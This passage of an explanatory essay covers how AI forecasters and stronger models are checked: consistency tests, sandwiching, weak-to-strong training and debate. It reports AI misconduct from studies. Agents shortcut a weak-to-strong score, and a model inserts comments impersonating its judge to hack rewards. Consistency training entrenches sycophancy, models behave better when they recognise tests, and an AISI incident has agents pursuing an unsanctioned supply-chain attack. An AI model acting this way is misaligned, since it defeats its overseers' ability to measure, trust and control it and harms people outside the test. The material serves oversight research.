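The conditional check was a good guide to accuracy on both sets of questions. The negation check was a poor guide because, on news questions, the forecasters that did better on it tended to be less accurate. The researchers acknowledge that part of the overall correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency was only a slightly better guide than the exam, and the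 number of forecasters was small.

Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relationship between consistency and accuracy in fifteen newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. They asked each model for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. A trader could have guaranteed a profit against every model, averaging between 0.2 and 20 cents per dollar of contracts depending on the model. The models' ranking by consistency largely matched their ranking by Brier score (correlation 0.91). But several models may have trained on data from the test period, and a model that had memorised the returns would be both accurate and perfectly consistent.

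Improving a forecaster's accuracy should tend to improve its consistency, because a forecaster who knew the correct probabilities would pass every valid consistency check. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a model to predict outcomes reduced its arbitrage violations by 15%, though its negation answers became less consistent. However, a forecaster can become more consistent without learning anything about the world.

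Evaluators can apply these checks long before a question resolves. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of their models, about daily returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found average guaranteed profits of 0.7–0.8 cents per dollar at each horizon. But both studies measured how consistency relates to accuracy on short-range questions, so nobody yet knows whether the models that are most consistent about the distant future will also be the most accurate.

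### How little a consistent forecaster needs to know

A system that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks. It passes the negation check because its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 100%, and it gives the same answer to every paraphrase. It fails the conditional check because a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B given A imply a 25% chance of both, but the system answers 50%. This may be one reason the conditional check was a better guide to accuracy than the negation check.

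A slightly more sophisticated system could pass all ten with forecasts that are just as uninformative. It would treat every basic event as a separate coin toss and calculate the other probabilities from there, giving 50% to each of two unrelated events, 25% to both happening and 75% to at least one. Andrews and Sarkar describe the opposite extreme, a forecaster who is also perfectly consistent but is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

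*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains why adding more logical checks can't solve this problem. By a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a set of probabilities gives bettors no way to guarantee a profit if and only if some probability distribution fits all of them. Once a forecaster's answers pass that test, no further test based on the rules of probability can reject them, even though the distribution behind them could be arbitrary.

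Consistency also depends on how the evaluator asks. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions about a stock's next return in one prompt, instead of in separate sessions, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. The model had no new information about the stock, but it could now make its answers fit together. Its answers became much less consistent when the person asking added an irrelevant remark about having a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Evaluators can therefore expose more contradictions by asking related questions in separate sessions.

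### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can use consistency checks to correct forecasts as well as test them. Paleka and colleagues built a system that generated related questions, found contradictions in a model's answers and adjusted the answers to remove them. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably on other checks, and they were not reliably more accurate.

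A contradiction between two answers doesn't show which one is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction sets both chances to 45%. If the correct chances are 50% and 40%, this improves both answers. If they are 40% and 30%, the first answer was already right and the adjustment makes it wrong.

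The adjustment lowers the combined Brier penalty of the two forecasts whatever happens, but the guaranteed improvement is tiny. If the candidate loses, for example, the total falls only from 0.410 to 0.405. Someone who cares about just one of the two questions has no guarantee that the forecast for it will improve.

Yuan and colleagues trained a second language model to decide which answer to trust by reading the reasoning behind a set of related forecasts and revising them. The training rewarded accuracy and penalised inconsistency and large departures from the original forecasts. They tested the method on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, with original forecasts from GPT-5.1. In the table, negative figures are improvements. The last column covers the rule that the chances of all possible outcomes must total 100%.

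| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Full method without the inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% |
| Full method without the original reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Smallest adjustment that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 instructed to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

Two of the methods removed every contradiction, yet one of them made the forecasts less accurate. The inconsistency penalty made the full method much more consistent but had no significant effect on its accuracy, which depended far more on access to the original reasoning. When repeated forecasts of the same question replaced the related questions, the Brier score still improved by 8.9%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore did not depend on resolving contradictions between different questions.

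Training a model to agree with itself can also reinforce a fault. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) deliberately gave language models one of several faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One fault was sycophancy, tested by having a user propose a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem and ask whether it was right. The training usually reduced some faults, such as exploiting loopholes in a task to get a high score. But depending on the method, it reduced sycophancy in only 12–42% of runs and more often made it worse. Most of these methods compare answers to the same or similar questions rather than apply the rules of probability. Training that does apply those rules carries a similar risk, because an error that appears in every answer produces no disagreement to correct.

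Consistency training can still be useful. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *From Drift to Coherence* that when a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, its probabilities drift at first and then settle. Training reduced the drift and improved calibration without lowering accuracy. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train for consistency much more widely, but warn that a model might learn to avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious answers. They recommend combining consistency training with training that rewards helpful, specific answers.

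Passing a check is weaker evidence once developers have trained the model to pass it, as with conservation laws built into a weather model. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second AI system continually generate checks that the first is likely to fail. This would make the checks harder to memorize, but a system whose answers were consistent but false would still pass.

### Checks that use facts about the world

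A physicist can reject a single weather forecast if it implies that air appears from nothing, because physical laws restrict what can happen in the world. The rules of probability restrict only how answers can be combined. Nobody can use them to reject a single answer of 2% to the question about flood defences, or an answer of 98%, because each belongs to some consistent set of beliefs.

Some consistency checks are stronger because they also use facts about their subject. Fluri and colleagues' test of the 100-metre record depends on knowing that a record can't get slower. Their chess tests depend on the rules of the game, which are completely known. An engineer could similarly require the predicted chance of a flood to rise with sea level, all else equal. A system that answered 50% to everything would fail that test.

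But the engineer has to be sure that everything else stays the same. If she asks only how likely a flood is with half a metre of sea-level rise and with a full metre, a good forecaster might give the second case a lower chance, because a city facing a full metre would probably build a barrier. If she hadn't thought of the barrier, she could mistake that answer for an error.

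## Testing weaker judges on questions with known answers

An answer can pass every consistency check and still be wrong, so someone may have to judge an answer they could not have produced themselves. AI researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors. Most proposed solutions use AI systems to help the judge.

Before relying on a verification method where nobody knows the answer, researchers can test it on questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. The judge uses the method to reach a verdict, which the researchers compare with the known answer. Perfect-model tests of climate emulators work the same way, with a simulation providing the known answer.

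### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed testing oversight on tasks where a model is "sandwiched" between ordinary people, who are less capable than it is, and experts, who are more capable. The non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model that has learned from both good research and debunked claims. If doctors consistently find the advice sound, there is some reason to trust the non-experts' method on questions that no doctor could grade.

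Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early, simplified version of this test. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each of these questions. The researchers checked the answers against an answer key instead of asking experts.

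| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people working without it and better than the model alone. Some of them improvised a consistency check by asking the model about each possible answer separately and clearing the conversation in between.

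The evidence is limited, though, because the results come from four people per task. Each group started with five, but Bowman and colleagues excluded its best performer, who had beaten the model without help. A sandwiching test does need non-experts, but excluding these two people made it harder to notice cases where the model didn't help.

Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model. A supervisor who doesn't have the correct answers can't learn this way. Even with this feedback, participants' confidence on exam questions rose more than their accuracy. With the model's help, confidence rose from 54% to 80% and accuracy from 57% to 75%.

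In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people who can't reliably check software direct an AI system to build it, and experts who took no part in the work evaluate the result. But sandwiching only works while some experts are still better than the model.

### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. To find out how well the larger model could have done, they trained another copy on the correct answers. Their measure is:

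performance gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak supervisor) / (strong model's ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the strong model trained on its labels gets 75%, and the strong model trained on correct answers gets 90%, the fraction of the gap recovered is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones.

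The measure is unreliable when the gap is small. If the supervisor scores 88% and the ceiling is 90%, one percentage point of noise changes the result by 0.5. The measure also can't be calculated for a task nobody can grade, because all three figures depend on an answer key.

The strong models nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. On chess puzzles, the strong models recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. When predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, they usually recovered only about a tenth. This is worrying because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

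Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model has already learned much of what it needs, so the weaker supervisor's labels mainly have to bring out that knowledge. Researchers still disagree about why the strong model doesn't just copy its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several existing explanations, including the strong model's greater capacity and stopping training before the model learns all the supervisor's errors.

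Students learn some of those errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak required the correct answers. The ocean emulator whose skill declined late in training had the same problem.

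One remedy was to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. On language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size. Later work hasn't removed these limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues mathematically that the supervisor's quality limits what the student can achieve. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students still tend to fall short of models trained on correct answers, and that a supervisor's errors can do far more damage when the data shift.

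In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve weak-to-strong training for two small models. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a set of chat preferences. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days. However, they could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw a test score each time, so some of that improvement may come from selecting versions that scored well by chance.

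Tests on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same project, reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made results on coding worse. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, but the half-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 apparently has not been tested at that scale.

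The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. One agent found that the most common answer to each mathematics question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor and had the strong model pick that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. If they had looked only at the score, they would have concluded that weak supervision worked very well.

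### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so the honest side would tend to win even if the judge couldn't have found the answer alone.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. Each debater argued for one of two answers over three rounds and could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, the researchers used "consultancy", in which the judge questioned a single model arguing for an answer that was wrong half the time.

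| Help for the judge | Language model as judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

When the researchers made the models more persuasive, language-model judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. The debate result was encouraging because developers can train a model to persuade a judge without knowing the right answers themselves.

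But the judges in this experiment were at a disadvantage only because they hadn't read the story, so a debate could help them simply by supplying the right passage. A judge of superhuman work may have all the information and still be unable to follow it. Khan and colleagues also warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the information advantage by letting judges see the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual logic puzzle, along with a stronger model's solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7–16 points in three of five pairs of models, compared with hearing only from the model that had proposed the solution, and made no measurable difference in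 the other two.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an evaluator could test for both conditions before relying on a debate. Further rounds of argument did not measurably improve the results, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique.

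In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on unfamiliar science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance.

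The rise is less impressive than it looks because the judges started below 50%, so random guessing the second time would also have improved their score. The percentages imply about 92 judges, which puts the margin of error on the final figure at around ten points, enough to include 50%. The debates did correct some false beliefs, but this experiment doesn't show that they made the judges reliable.

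Language models did not benefit consistently as judges. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while a small version of Google's Gemma fell from 72% to 48%. The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together instead of competing. For one pair, this did 6.3% better than debate when the judge was weakest, but about 3% worse when the judge was stronger.

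*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed when the overseer is much weaker than the system it supervises. The study measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. At that gap, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other oversight games, including one about hidden backdoors in code. The rates fell further when the supervised system was stronger. These figures come from a model fitted to games, so they are a rough guide at best, but they suggest that a method that works with a slightly weaker judge may not work with a much weaker one.

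### Training a model to satisfy the judge

A judge faces a harder test when developers use its verdicts as rewards in training, because the model can then learn what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solution. In the debate version, the judge also read a critique, and the critic earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the known answers only to measure progress, except in a third version, which they trained on those answers for comparison.

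| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, measured from the model trained without a critic. Burns and colleagues would have measured from the weak supervisor, which solved 66.7% of the problems by itself. From that baseline, training without a critic recovered 56% of the gap and debate recovered 76%. Readers therefore can't compare figures for "gap recovered" across studies without checking each study's baseline.

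The critic made a more important difference later in training. Without it, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

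In early trials of debate, however, the critic learned to write at great length, which the judge favoured, and it won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, the model became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

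### From known answers to unknown ones

These experiments need questions with known answers, which limits what they can test. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. Elasky and Kenton used tasks that a program can grade. Such questions are more likely to have a decisive argument, such as an input that makes a faulty program crash. A question about how an untried policy would turn out may have no such argument.

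*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that most methods that split a hard task into smaller ones assume a person can judge each part correctly, but that on difficult research questions, experts may disagree about the parts too. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, though nobody yet knows how often that is true.

A small model's errors may also differ in kind from a person's. Suppose two supervisors each label 90% of answers correctly. One makes random errors, while the other is always wrong about a particular kind of question that makes up a tenth of the set. A strong student may not learn the random errors, because they form no pattern, and so reach 100%. If it learns the second supervisor's consistent error, it stays at 90%. The gap recovered is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. An experiment with a small model as supervisor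 can therefore mislead us if people's errors are more systematic than the small model's.

People's mistakes may also be easier to exploit when they know little about the subject. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when listeners were unsure, language models argued for false claims as persuasively as for true ones. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. These were conversations with a single model, so a debate might have gone better, but unsure listeners are the judges that scalable oversight is meant to help.

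A superhuman model could also learn to predict what its human judge believes instead of what is true. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but the researchers think these experiments may understate the danger. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so human errors should be easy for them to imitate, whereas the students had no such practice at imitating small models. If a future model did imitate its judge, the judge would find nothing wrong with its answers, just as a weather model that reproduces the errors in ERA5 scores well against ERA5.

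The experiments may also be too optimistic because the strong models had probably been trained on human discussions of similar tasks. The labels then only had to bring out knowledge that people had written down, and knowledge that no person has ever had might be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues found some reassurance in a test on images, where a strong model did much better than its weak supervisor even though it had been pretrained without labels.

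### Models that recognise a test

The text given to a language model may contain signs of a test, such as an exam-style question or an implausibly tidy set of files. If the model behaves differently when it detects them, its test results won't show how it behaves in ordinary use. A weather model doesn't have this problem, because it does the same calculation on atmospheric data whether or not anyone will score the result.

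This makes an apparent improvement hard to interpret. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a routine test of hacking ability in July 2026 in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one made through software that others rely on). If a later model attacked less often in a repeat of such a test, it might be safer, or it might only be better at recognising tests.

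Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. Then:

measured rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the model recognises half of the tests, evaluators measure a rate of 5%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, they measure 1%, so the model appears five times safer even though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a rough correction. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave as it would have anyway. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but realism can be dangerous. The agents in the July test had access to the open internet, so their actions could affect people outside the test.
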